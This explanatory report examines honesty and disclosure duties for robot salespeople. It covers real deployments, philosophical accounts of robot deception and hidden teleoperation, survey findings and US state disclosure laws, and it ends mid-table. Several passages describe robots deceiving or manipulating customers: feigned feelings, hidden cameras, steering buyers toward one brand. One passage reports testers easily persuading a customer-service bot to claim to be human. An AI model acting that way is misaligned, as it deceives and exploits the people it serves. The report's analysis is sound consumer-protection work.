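# Honesty and disclosure duties for robots that sell to the public

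## What is a robot salesperson, and what could it be dishonest about?

A robot seller is a physical robot that talks with members of the public to sell goods or services. The trader is the business it sells for. Shops have tried out talking robots for years. In 2025 and 2026, carmakers and retailers, most of them Chinese, began installing them in batches of a hundred or more, with a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to generate what they say. Most of the new robots are humanoids, which have a roughly human shape and visible mechanical parts. An android, by contrast, imitates a real person, with artificial skin, hair and clothes.

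A human salesperson may mislead customers about a product, and consumer law has long dealt with that. A robot can do the same, and customers can also be wrong about the robot itself. Legislators have responded mainly by requiring identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with a machine and not a human. They wrote most of those rules for chatbots and social media accounts, where the customer sees little but text. Such a rule is an odd fit for a jointed plastic robot in a shop, because almost everyone can already see that it is a machine, while most of what would matter to a buyer stays hidden.

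### Robots that advise

The best-known robot car seller is Mornine, a humanoid that the Chinese carmaker Chery developed with its robotics arm, AiMOGA. Chery (2025) announced in April that the robot had started work as an "Intelligent Sales Consultant" at the Joystar dealership in Kuala Lumpur, where it welcomes visitors, introduces the cars and guides test drives. On 26 April, Chery handed over a first batch of 220 robots. Monika (2025), in *Chery delivers first AiMOGA humanoid robots*, lists sales consultation and vehicle recommendations among their functions, so the robot is meant to influence customers' choices as well as serve drinks.

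A robot that has been delivered may not yet be in use, though. CarSifu, a Malaysian motoring site, reported in *Chery hands over first batch of humanoid robots to dealers* that one of the 220 was bound for a Malaysian dealer and that Chery had two more in stock for dealers to try out. Each cost about RM300,000, so Chery was considering leasing them instead. Later that year, AiMOGA's *World's First* named dealerships in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa where Mornine was in use.

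AiMOGA's totals since then don't separate the robots that sell cars from those that do other work. The company had delivered 2,000 robots to more than 60 countries and regions by the end of July 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AiMOGA's Global Cumulative Deliveries Surpass 2,000 Units* (2026), and in October AiMOGA (2026) put its sales at over 3,000. Its robots also direct traffic and sort hospital patients, and Chinese cities took 110 of the police model in the first half of 2026 alone.

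On 28 September 2026 the cookware maker ASD and the robot company AgiBot began a three-day live broadcast from ASD stores in Wenling, Shanghai and Wuxi to promote a wider roll-out of 100 AgiBot Lingxi X2 humanoids in 100 ASD stores. The robots' job title is "store promoter", according to *智元与爱仕达合作落地 机器人灵犀X2入驻爱仕达百家门店* in the financial daily 证券时报. The X2 is half-size, which helps between narrow shelves. The local outlet 浦东观察 describes its routine in *浦东智造”硅基伙伴，“叩响”大众日常生活大门* (2026). The robot greets the customer, asks about family size, eating habits and budget, and proposes a pan within 30 seconds. It explains the product, leads the way to the shelf, and calls a human colleague if the request gets complicated. Human staff are also involved in discounts, stock checks and closing the sale.

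ASD published its own count for the three days, which appears in a promotional article, 中华网's *一口锅与一台机器人的相遇* (2026): 2,460 hours of running time, 95,400 customers received, 289,300 interactions and 48,400 code scans. A little arithmetic helps here. A hundred robots on ten-hour shifts would have run for 3,000 hours, so these ran for about four fifths of that. Even if they never stood idle, they gave the average customer roughly a minute and a half and three exchanges. Anything a robot seller ought to tell people about itself has to fit into that. (ASD also credits the robots with higher sales, as the Hong Kong newspaper 星島日報 reported in *AI人形機械人進駐廚具門市 人機協同帶動銷售增長* (2026).)

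A hundred machines is quite a lot for robotics, though few for retail. The research firm Omdia counted 13,318 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 for all purposes, according to the business reporter 缪 (2026) in *具身智能竞争逻辑生变，爱仕达联手智元创新押注真实场景落地*.

### Robots that fetch

Many other "robot shop assistants" work much more like vending machines. The Galbot G1, from the Beijing company Galbot, is 1.73 metres tall and rolls on wheels. In 九派新闻's *人形机器人“上岗”武汉一零售商店* (2026), a reporter describes buying from one in Wuhan on 28 August. The customer orders and pays on a tablet at the shop window, and the robot picks the item off the shelf and hands it over in under a minute, joking as it works. The article also says the G1 greets customers, helps them choose and explains the goods, although the purchase it describes went through the tablet. It reports that the robot works in more than a hundred supermarkets,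 pharmacies and tourist shops. DoNews' *银河通用Galbot持证卖药，人形机器人解锁医药零售场景* describes a Galbot filling an order in under three minutes at half past two in the morning, in a closed Shanghai pharmacy with no customer there to persuade.

Four shops staffed by robots opened in Hefei, in eastern China, in August 2026. Their wheeled humanoids recognise, pick up and deliver goods such as bottled drinks (Xinhua, *Wheeled robot shop assistants now serve customers in China's Hefei*, 2026). Zerith, a Hefei company, builds a similar shop of just over ten square metres and opened three pilot stores in Shanghai in March. Its robot takes spoken orders and chats with customers while they wait (People's Daily Online, *In E China's Hefei, robots break out of the exhibition hall*, 2026).

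Whether these robots count as salespeople depends on what they say to customers. In Wuhan, customers chose and paid before the robot moved, so it had little chance to influence them, apart from its cheerful calls to come and look at the tablet. A robot that takes orders by voice and makes conversation is closer to being a salesperson. The trader could have it suggest a more expensive drink by changing only what it talks about.

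Companies have plans that go well beyond this. Chery's Omoda and Jaecoo brands intend to use Mornine in their Brazilian dealerships from the end of 2026, according to Barreto (2026) in *Omoda & Jaecoo venderá robôs humanoides e até cão robótico no Brasil*. News On Japan's *Humanoid Robots Set to Enter Japanese Convenience Stores* reports that the Thai-based developer of the C1, a shop humanoid with facial expressions and more than 20 languages, hopes to bring it to Japanese convenience stores as early as 2027. Landymore (2026), in *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees*, describes a round-the-clock shop that a single humanoid was to run. In Auto Express' *i, Showroom*, the company gave no date for the 73 Omoda and Jaecoo showrooms in Britain, saying only that Mornine demonstrates "the art of the possible". AiMOGA holds the European CE certificate, which it says lets it sell and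 deploy its robots across the EU, but the certificate is not evidence that any robot is selling there.

### What the machine consists of

The customer sees the robot's body, which may walk, like Mornine, or roll, like the Galbot, whose wheeled base carries a lifting column with two arms on top. Cameras and microphones send information about the surroundings to the rest of the machine. Mornine combines sight and speech to interpret commands, gestures and the layout of the showroom. Its makers advertise ten languages and a recognition accuracy of "up to 95%", so even at its best it presumably mishears about one time in twenty.

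The robot's words come from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a conversation with suitable replies. Mornine uses two, Chery's own CheryGPT and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because a language model composes each reply anew, it can answer questions that nobody foresaw, which a recorded announcement cannot do, but the trader cannot review everything the robot will tell customers in advance.

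The trader can instruct the model. The trader's instructions and product information go to the model along with the customer's words and shape every answer, but the customer never sees them. CarSifu mentions cloud-based tools that can turn Mornine into an expert adviser on a new subject within an hour, which is useful for a dealer with a new car to explain. A trader could presumably also use these tools to tell the model to recommend whichever product has the highest margin, and the robot would look and sound the same as before.

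Finally, a person at a distance may control the robot, wholly or in part, which is called teleoperation. The operator might free a stuck arm, or listen through the microphones and supply an answer that the robot speaks in its usual voice. ASD describes human colleagues who work beside its robots on the shop floor. Neither its account nor Chery's mentions a remote operator, and a customer could not tell whether there was one.

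### Deception, manipulation and disclosure

Deception means causing or maintaining a false belief, by words, looks, behaviour or silence. It is broader than lying and does not require an intention, so the term can apply to a robot without settling whether machines have intentions. For example, a robot deceives by its looks if its painted eyes point at the floor and lead a customer to believe it isn't watching, while a camera in its chest films them.

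Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of giving it reasons. It often accompanies deception but does not require it. Suppose a robot has two pans left and says so when its camera detects hesitation in the customer's face. The statement is true, but the robot manipulates the customer by timing it to exploit that hesitation. A robot that gives a false figure for how long a non-stick coating lasts deceives the customer without manipulating them, because it offers their judgement a reason, though a bad one.

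Disclosure is the usual remedy. Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and interest disclosure means telling them whom the machine acts for and what it is rewarded for. Interest disclosure would probably be more useful to a shopper who can already see that the seller is a robot.

### Six things to be wrong about

An imaginary case, similar to ASD's stores but less innocent, combines all of this. A humanoid robot with visible joints and a natural voice sells pans in a shop that stocks several brands, and the trader has instructed it to favour one of them. It uses a camera to read customers' moods from their faces, and a remote operator is on call. (ASD and AgiBot advertise visual recognition, but not mood reading.) A customer who talks to this robot could be mistaken about six things.

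1. Whether it is a machine. With its joints on show, this mistake is unlikely, although customers can believe odd things about an obvious robot. Traders do like to blur the edges. The ASD store in Wenling gave its robot a staff badge and a pet name, and in AiMOGA's *From Presentation to Full-Service Reception* (2025) Mornine is "she" and has the abilities of a "human assistant".

2. Whom it serves and what it is rewarded for. Questions about family, diet and budget are what a helpful friend would ask, and a headline like Xinhua's *Humanoid robots as your new cookware shopping buddy* (2026) encourages the thought. "Store promoter" is the more candid title. In an ASD store the customer can at least guess whose pans the robot will recommend; in the imaginary shop, with several brands on the shelf, the instruction to favour one is invisible. The reward matters too. ASD's trial assessed its robots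 partly on whether customers scanned the code, and if developers go on to train a model on such a score, the model will drift towards whatever talk produces scans.

3. Whether a person is operating it. Someone who takes the pan seller for software may tell it things about money or health that she would keep from a stranger, while a stranger listens. She may also admire a clever answer that the operator typed. When a company calls a robot's performance "fully autonomous", as AiMOGA did of Mornine's stage talk in seven languages, the audience has to take its word.

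4. What it senses and stores. ASD's chairman, Chen Helin, calls the shop a testing ground, and the promotional article has him caring less about how many pans the robots sell now than about what they accumulate while selling. He wants to spend six months to a year refining a model specially for retail. ASD's agreement with AgiBot covers the collection of real-world data and the training of models, and Zerith feeds data from its shops back into its own database. The customer who thinks she is only buying a pan is therefore also helping to train a product. Chen does not spell out whether the robots keep faces and voices. AiMOGA already uses face recognition in Mobo, a robot for the home, to link stored data to each member of the family.

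5. What it can do or feel. The pan seller may say that it loves a certain wok, though it has never eaten anything. It may seem to understand cooking when it is good at sentences about cooking. Feeling is already a selling point elsewhere in the trade: AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the promise that such a machine "will love you unconditionally".

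6. The product. This is the oldest kind of sales dishonesty, and a language model adds a new source of it, since it can produce a fluent false statement about a pan without anyone having asked for one. The trader's interest has not gone away either. Chen plans to send robots into 100,000 residential compounds over three years, where they would explain the hidden dangers of old pans and recommend new ones. The warnings may be perfectly sound. They would still come from a company that sells pans.

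Identity disclosure addresses the first of these and does little about the rest. It is useful in one variant of the case, where the same robot is a lifelike android with skin, hair and a shop uniform, but the voice, instructions, camera and operator are unchanged. A customer may then take it for a human member of staff. Telling her it is a robot corrects that mistake, but doesn't tell her about the favoured brand.

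## What do customers get wrong about a machine that is plainly a machine?

A customer who can see that a humanoid is a robot still has to guess what it can do. She will probably guess from what she knows about shop assistants, who see with their eyes and have usually heard you if they nod. She also assumes, from what she knows about machines, that nobody is inside. All these assumptions can be wrong about a robot seller, and seeing its joints won't correct them.

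### Lies, feigned states and hidden abilities

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), sorts robot deception by what the false belief is about. He says a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a sentence or a glance, in a way that breaks the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or of somebody behind it. In a shop, that end is usually easy to identify. An honest malfunction doesn't count as deception because it serves no such end.

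- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A pan seller claims that a coating lasts ten years when it lasts two.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks. The pan seller says that it loves a certain wok.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability or state that the robot has. The pan seller turns its eyes away and goes on filming.

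Danaher spends little time on lies about the world because he thinks the rules for humans also apply to robots. If a salesman may not invent a figure for the coating, a robot may not either.

Feigned states are more controversial. Sherry Turkle, a well-known critic of social robots, objects to machines that laugh or express concern, because they suggest a mutual relationship that doesn't exist. Danaher replies with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can inspect another person's feelings, he argues, so people judge by behaviour whether a partner's love is genuine. Biology and brains don't outrank that evidence: some people lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave like everyone else, and nobody discounts their feelings on that account. So if a robot's behaviour points to some state consistently and completely enough, people are entitled to treat the state as real, and the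 signal isn't deceptive merely because a machine gives it. (This is a claim about evidence. Danaher leaves open what minds are.)

That seems to allow a robot to say it loves woks, but the conditions are demanding. Danaher says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see. People would have to check whether it can, say, describe a visitor's clothes or follow her round the room with its gaze. And a robot that acts affectionate but works against its user may be a "false friend", because its behaviour is inconsistent. A robot that expresses concern about a customer's budget and then steers her to the most expensive pan would be inconsistent in this way, so some sales patter is deceptive even on this lenient theory. But the customer has to notice the inconsistency, and customers in the ASD cookware stores spent only about a minute and a half on average with the robots.

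Danaher worries most about robots that hide their abilities. He calls this betrayal, drawing on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's account. Margalit distinguishes thick relations, such as family and friendship, which carry duties of loyalty, from thin ones, which carry few duties beyond basic moral and legal rules. Betrayal breaks a thick relation, typically because one party has been serving an outsider. Danaher thinks people can have thick relations with companion robots, which their makers design to win affection. Secret spying by a companion robot for a company is therefore worse than other digital spying.

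The argument about betrayal doesn't transfer well to shops. Margalit's standard example of a thin relation is a market exchange, and Danaher considers a customer's relation to a robot barista thin too, so a robot seller can hardly betray an ordinary customer. That might change if the trader presented the robot as a friend, and Danaher notes that the law imposes loyalty on some professionals, such as lawyers. Even without such a tie, secret filming in a shop is deception, and Danaher doubts that a company could excuse it by citing its need for marketing insights.

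In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, a paper on robots and informed consent, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that Danaher is too lenient about feigned states. They read him as saying that a robot that seems more capable than it is can at worst make people overcautious, like someone who guards her privacy from a robot whose eyes can't see. (Danaher's own reason for leniency concerns evidence.) They reply that people who overestimate a robot may also trust it too much and make bad decisions as a result.

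The objection seems right in a shop. Suppose a customer says she has an induction hob, and the robot holds her gaze and nods. As Berzuk and colleagues point out, a robot that seems to be paying attention may only be tracking a face. If its speech recognition missed the word "induction", she may go home with a pan that won't heat up, and a hidden ability would not be the cause. Danaher could answer that a few more questions would have exposed how little the robot had understood, but the nod removed the customer's reason to ask them.

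Berzuk and colleagues make a similar point about outright lies. A customer may suppose that a robot gets its facts from the internet, and so believe it more readily than a clerk who relies on memory. If so, the same false figure does more harm when a robot gives it, and rules written for human staff may be too weak.

### Misleading eyes

Researchers use the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for human-like features that give a false impression of what a robot is doing. In *Averting Robot Eyes*, Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017) proposed "honest anthropomorphism" as one of five privacy principles for home robots. In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Leong and Selinger (2019) then classified the ways a robot can violate this principle and the harms that follow.

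The standard example is what customers infer from a robot's eyes. People infer a lot from a shop assistant's eyes, including what he cannot see. A customer who steps behind him to count the money in her purse assumes he isn't watching. With a robot, she would be wrong if it had a rear-facing camera. Some cameras also detect infra-red, which human eyes cannot.

A robot's face may also lead customers to assume that its memory is like a person's. A human clerk who haggles with a customer has probably forgotten her a few months later. *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog, 2015) quotes the legal scholar Ryan Calo as saying that robot shopping assistants, unlike ordinary clerks, can record and process every aspect of a transaction, and that face recognition makes it easy to identify the customer again.

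Leong and Selinger, as Danaher reports them, think that people draw such inferences automatically and are therefore easy to exploit. They want robots to signal clearly what they are doing. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher also discusses, see the automatic response as a reason to worry less. They think a robot's smile helps the robot and the person coordinate, and that the person can respond to it without believing anything false. That may well be true of smiles, but a customer who opens a purse in front of a robot's camera falsely believes that nobody can see inside.

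Danaher also complains that Leong and Selinger don't distinguish eyes that cannot see from cameras that nobody notices. The difference matters to a designer. If a robot's only camera were in its eyes, it would see roughly where it seems to look, but a nod would still not mean that it had understood.

### How much people mind

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's categories on the public in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. Each of their 498 online participants read one of three short stories and rated the robot's behaviour from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve).

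In one of the stories, a robot in a home goods store helps an employee called Anita carry a couch. It has no feelings, but it complains that it will be sore tomorrow and that they don't get paid enough. Anita is concerned, so she tells it to stop and fetches another colleague.

| What the robot did | Average approval | Participants who called it deceptive | Participants who thought nobody else had deceived |
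|---|---|---|---|
| Told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon | +22.7 | 55% | 79% |
| Filmed a guest in a rented house without his knowledge while cleaning | −74.6 | 73% | 20% |
| Complained of soreness to a colleague in a shop | −39.3 | 55% | 75% |

On average, people disapproved of the feigned soreness, and just over half called it deceptive. This fits poorly with Danaher's view that such displays usually aren't deception. Rosero and colleagues had expected this story to leave more people unsure than the others did, because ethicists have argued about it for so long, but it didn't.

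The scores are weaker evidence about the three categories than the table suggests, because the stories differ in many other ways. The lie spares a sick woman fresh grief, so its score of +22.7 does not show that people would accept a trader's lie about a non-stick coating, which spares nobody anything. The filming takes place where the guest is staying, and people might mind a camera less in a shop. The robot that pretends to be sore deceives a colleague, not a customer, and somebody else has to carry the couch. About a third of the participants also failed to name the intended behaviour when the researchers asked what they had been rating.

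The last column is probably more useful. Of the 161 people who read about the secret filming, 111 said the owner or manager of the house had been deceptive too. Some excused the camera, mostly because of the recent robberies mentioned in the story, but 58 thought nothing could justify it. If shoppers reason the same way, they will blame the shop for what they find out about its robot.

### The person behind the robot

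Sometimes a person secretly operates a robot that seems to act by itself. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz set-up, and they have used it on real customers.

In July 2021, Song, Baba and colleagues placed two small humanoid robots with blinking LED eyes in an Osaka bakery (*Service Robots in a Bakery Shop*, 2022). One greeted passers-by at the entrance and the other recommended bread inside. Two women in their twenties, a drama club student and a voice actor, watched through the robots' video, spoke through the robots and could direct their gaze. Software altered the women's voices to suit the robots' childlike bodies, and the researchers told them not to admit that they were human if a customer asked. Customers who read a notice board knew about the experiment and the filming, but the instruction was meant to keep them from finding out about the operators.

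Researchers analysed video of 12,461 people passing the robot at the entrance. About 3% stopped, and more than half of those spoke to it. Most of them didn't discuss bread but asked about the robot, chatted about their own lives and hobbies, or put strange questions to it to see how well it could converse. The strange questions were a sensible way to test a machine, but a drama student was answering for the robot, so the people who chatted about their lives were confiding in a stranger.

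Song and colleagues used operators because they wanted natural conversation in a noisy shop, and the university's ethics committee approved the study. *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks* (2022) describes another trial with teleoperated robots of the same model, which ran in two bakeries for 15 days in April 2022, again with a notice about the experiment and the filming.

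A hidden operator makes a robot look more intelligent than it is. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), participants rated a robot as more intelligent when a person controlled it than when it ran on its own. They also found the work more fluent, so they had noticed a real difference. Someone who doesn't know about the operator will credit the machine for that difference and expect the same performance when it runs on its own.

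Companies can profit when customers overestimate a robot's abilities. At Tesla's event in October 2024, people partly controlled the humanoid robots on display. Schultz, Scorici and Seele (2022) argue that corporations which stage robots as humanlike can let observers believe in unrealistic abilities. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has long dealt with rigged demonstrations. Hartzog recalls its case against Campbell's, which had put marbles at the bottom of a soup bowl so that the soup seemed to contain more vegetables. A hidden operator similarly makes a robot seem more capable than it is.

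A shopper isn't buying the robot, though, and the bigger problem for her may be that a hidden human operator is listening. Hartzog cites the robotics researchers Jacqueline Kory Westlund and Cynthia Breazeal, who warn that people may feel betrayed when they learn of the operator. Under the FTC's test, an omission can count as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment. Hartzog asks when a secret operator would meet that test but doesn't answer. Presumably it depends on what the customer would have done had she known. She may not care who recommended a bun, but she may care a great deal who heard about her debts when she asked a robot in a car showroom about monthly payments.

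Danaher proposes asking, in all such cases, whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play writes the letters with which another man woos Roxane, so that she falls in love with a person who doesn't exist. The comparison fits a teleoperated seller almost literally, except that the robot has two parties behind it, the operator who supplies the words and the trader who pays for them.

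### Why "I am a robot" can mislead

Suppose a customer in the bakery asks whether she is talking to a human and is told "I am a robot". That is true of the body, which she could already see. But she was asking about the conversation, and she will naturally conclude, wrongly, that software composes the replies and nobody is listening. Danaher mentions a term for this, paltering, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. A trader who had every robot introduce itself as a robot could unintentionally mislead customers in the same way, making those who had wondered whether somebody was listening more confident that nobody was.

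"A member of staff can hear you and may answer through me" would be better, and takes only a few seconds to say. But it has to be true when the robot says it, and the degree of human control varies. The roboticist Laurel Riek, whom Hartzog quotes, describes a spectrum from full autonomy to full teleoperation. A robot might run by itself all morning, then need an operator for one awkward question about a refund.

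Even when no human is operating the robot, telling customers that it is a machine does less than one might hope. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, rank machines from 0 to 3 by how human they claim to be. A humanlike robot that tells people "I am just a robot" is still at level 1, which they call transparent deception, because its human features still influence people. They would make level 1 the standard for most uses. A robot that sells pans, says "I've picked this one for you" and never mentions that it is a machine is probably at level 2. They would allow that only for a strong reason, such as helping people to learn or to live more healthily. A robot that says it loves a wok is at level 3, which they reserve for emergencies such as talking someone out of suicide, and selling cookware seems unlikely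 to justify either level.

*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses "partial deception" to describe people who know they face a machine but still respond to it socially, often without noticing. Danaher would dispute the word "deception" here, but the effect is the same whatever it is called. If the response doesn't depend on a mistake about what the machine is, telling people that it is a machine won't remove the response.

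A short announcement can still be useful if it covers the right things. Boxie, a robot that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built to coax stories out of people, had a rather candid script, which Hartzog prints. It told people that it came from the university's Media Lab and was making a film for the lab's website, and that they could press a green button to take part or a red one to send it away. People still told it their stories after hearing how they would be used. Boxie is a favourite example of a cute machine that people will tell anything, and Berzuk and colleagues use it that way.

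### When the robot looks human

Customers can mistake an android for a person, a mistake that visible joints prevent. Researchers have tried an android as a salesperson in a department store, where, according to Song and colleagues, it served nearly twice as many customers as the human clerk. That figure doesn't show how many customers were fooled. Some may have thought the android was a human clerk, and others may have come over because they had heard it was a robot.

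How long an android must pass for human depends on its job. A second or two is enough for one that bows to people at the door, but one that sells pans has to pass throughout a conversation at close range, where a late reply or a stiff mouth could give it away. Customers are therefore probably most likely to mistake an android for a person from across the shop. A customer may well discover the truth as she gets closer, but by then she has already walked over, thinking it was a person.

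The law may not be much help to a customer who never discovers the mistake. Berzuk and colleagues, who write mainly about Canada, explain that a written contract can be void if one party deceived the other about who they were. When people deal face to face, courts presume strongly that each can judge whom they are dealing with, and more of the risk falls on the person who gets it wrong. That is reasonable when both parties are human, but a good android's appearance is what misleads the customer.

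A human operator complicates matters further, because the android's face is artificial but a person chooses its words. "I am a robot" would correct the customer's belief about the face but mislead her about who is talking to her. "I am human" would do the reverse. An honest answer has to tell her that a person is speaking through a machine.

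## Which American disclosure laws reach a robot in a shop?

No general federal statute makes a machine identify itself to American shoppers. Several states have passed such laws, but they differ so much that DLA Piper, in *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), likens a diagram of them to "a mess of concentric circles". The imaginary pan seller, in both its humanoid and android versions, is a good test case for these laws. The analysis first assumes that software, not a remote operator, composes every word.

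### Laws about online accounts

California's bot law, SB 1001, dates from 2018. *Section 17940* of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) defines a bot as "an automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A robot in a shop isn't an account and doesn't appear on a website, so the law covers neither the humanoid nor the android, even if many customers mistake the android for a member of staff.

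A determined lawyer could argue that the robot's words come from software and that this software is a "digital application", but the bot would still have to be an account. The law could apply if the trader put the same language model in a chat window on its website, so it might cover advice about a pan on a customer's phone but not the same advice in the shop.

Even online, SB 1001 is hard to break. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the trader must intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive her about the content of the communication and encourage a purchase. A trader who gives a bot a human name but tells the truth about the goods may well escape liability. A clear disclosure also removes liability. ABTL (2019) noted that the law does not specify a penalty. According to Mondaq's *California's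 New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, individuals can't sue under it, though they may try California's unfair competition law.

New Jersey dropped the intent requirement. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), anyone who uses an online bot in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate must disclose it at the outset. The penalty is $2,500 for the first offence, $5,000 for the second and $10,000 for each later one. The act again defines a bot as "an automated online account", so it doesn't cover a robot in a shop, though the rule would be useful there. DLA Piper's summary leaves out the words "online account", so a shopkeeper who read only that might think the act covered her robot.

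The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), a bill known as AB 410, would have changed the state's definition of a bot to cover an "automated online account or application" that a reasonable person could believe is human. The bot would have had to identify itself when it first communicated with someone and answer truthfully if asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The bill would not have covered the humanoid, since no reasonable person would think it was human. It might have covered the android, if "online" describes only the account and not the application.

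AB 410's supporters had a practical reason for requiring truthful answers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) describes a test of a Bland AI customer service bot that had been instructed to disclose that it was AI. Testers easily persuaded it to claim to be human, so a trader can't assume that one line of instructions will prevent a robot from doing the same. The paper also paraphrases the existing definition of a bot as an account designed to mimic a person's, but that wording isn't in the code. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025.

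### Laws about machines that could pass for human

Maine's law isn't limited to online trade. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade and commerce* (2025) prohibits a trader from using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human being, unless the trader clearly notifies the consumer that they aren't. The law defines a chatbot as any program that simulates human conversation in text or sound, which includes the software in a talking robot. The phrase "any other computer technology" presumably covers the rest of the robot.

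Both pan sellers fall within the law, but only the android is likely to need a notice, because a sighted customer can tell from the humanoid's joints that it is a robot. A blind customer, however, hears only a natural voice asking about her family and offering her a pan. Nothing in the statute suggests that a reasonable consumer must be able to see, so a careful trader would have the humanoid tell her that it is a robot.

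The law requires the notice to be "clear and conspicuous" but doesn't specify its form or timing. A badge on the android's uniform might satisfy a court if the letters were large enough, though nobody could read it from across the shop. A breach violates the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, and according to DLA Piper, plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone was misled or injured.

In September 2026 California adopted a similar test for large firms in AB 1609, a law that grew out of irritation with automated customer service. The Senate Judiciary Committee began its analysis by observing that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them", and a telephone workers' union sponsored the bill. The debate was about chat windows and phone queues, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) describes the duty to offer a human agent as concerning a feature on the firm's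 website.

The enacted text, which CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, applies beyond websites. It defines a "customer service chatbot" as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and that a business uses for customer service relating to sales, including service to prospective customers. The pan seller meets every part of this definition. The law separately defines businesses that operate mainly online, so its drafters knew how to limit a term to the internet and didn't do so here. A court could still exclude robots because people don't ordinarily call them chatbots, but it would have to set the law's own definition aside.

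A business covered by the law may not represent that a chatbot is human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must also disclose that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", in the same medium the chatbot uses with the customer. A talking android would therefore have to say this aloud, not just wear a badge. A humanoid doesn't have to tell a sighted customer, who can see that it is a robot.

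The law may also require the shop to give customers access to a human agent. During business hours, customers must be able to ask for one on "all platforms" through which the business provides customer service, and a spoken request is enough. The business must then make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. This duty applies whether or not anyone has mistaken the machine for a person. A shop with staff on the floor could meet it by calling somebody over, while a shop run by a single robot would need someone available remotely. But the law doesn't define "platform" on its own, so it isn't certain that a robot in a shop counts as one.

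The larger limitation is that AB 1609 binds only businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue, which would include a national chain but probably not a local cookware shop. A car showroom might also be exempt if the seller is an independent dealer rather than the carmaker. The law also leaves a gap for walk-in shoppers. It defines a "customer" as someone who lives in California and determines residence by account address, which a person who pays cash for a pan may not have. She could probably still rely on the disclosure duty, which refers to a "reasonable person", but the right to a human agent belongs to customers.

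Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. As an ordinary California statute, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Utah's duty to answer

Of the states covered here, only Utah has an identity rule that clearly applies to a robot even if it deceives no one. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose that the customer is interacting with AI and not a human if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks. The definition of generative AI covers systems that are trained on data and simulate human conversation through text, audio or visual communication, so the rule applies to a conversation with a robot in a shop as well as one on a screen.

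This rule protects the android's customers less than Maine's does, because a customer who has no doubts won't ask. It helps the humanoid's customers more, since someone who can see the joints might still wonder whether a person is speaking through the robot. The rule entitles her to an answer if she asks "Am I talking to a human or a computer?" but not if she asks "Who pays you?"

A supplier that does not want to rely on the robot to recognise the question can use a safe harbour. The state won't take action if the robot clearly discloses, at the outset and throughout the interaction, that it is generative AI, not human, or an AI assistant. The state's consumer protection division can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation, and a supplier that breaks an order can be fined up to $5,000 more each time.

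People in licensed occupations have a stricter duty. If they use generative AI for high-risk interactions, which include medical or financial advice that a customer might rely on for an important personal decision, they must disclose it prominently, and at the start if the interaction is spoken. This wouldn't apply to a robot selling pans, but a robot that advised customers on medicines on a pharmacist's behalf might have to identify itself before anyone asked.

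### Loans and advertisements

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, unless that was obvious to a reasonable person, an exception much like the EU's. The governor signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

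The new law concerns automated systems that materially influence "consequential decisions" in fields such as lending, insurance and employment. It excludes language systems that only provide information, so probably neither pan seller has any duties under it. The law could apply to a robot in a car showroom if the robot collected a customer's details and its output helped decide whether she got a loan. The business would then have to notify her beforehand and, if it refused the loan, explain the decision. That explanation would not cover why the robot recommended the car.

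New York and California also have laws on "synthetic performers" in advertisements. New York's definition, which DLA Piper quotes, covers "a digitally created asset" that gives the impression of a human performer in a visual or audiovisual advertisement. California's SB 1050, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, covers advertisements that prominently feature such a performer and extends to voice-overs. An android is a physical object talking to one customer. If the trader played a video beside it of a computer-generated cook praising the pans, these laws might require a disclosure for the video but not for the android's sales talk.

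With software composing every word, the results for the two robots are these:

| Law | Humanoid with visible joints | Android | Penalty or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Outside the law | Outside the law | None specified |
| New Jersey bot act | Outside the law | Outside the law | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 |
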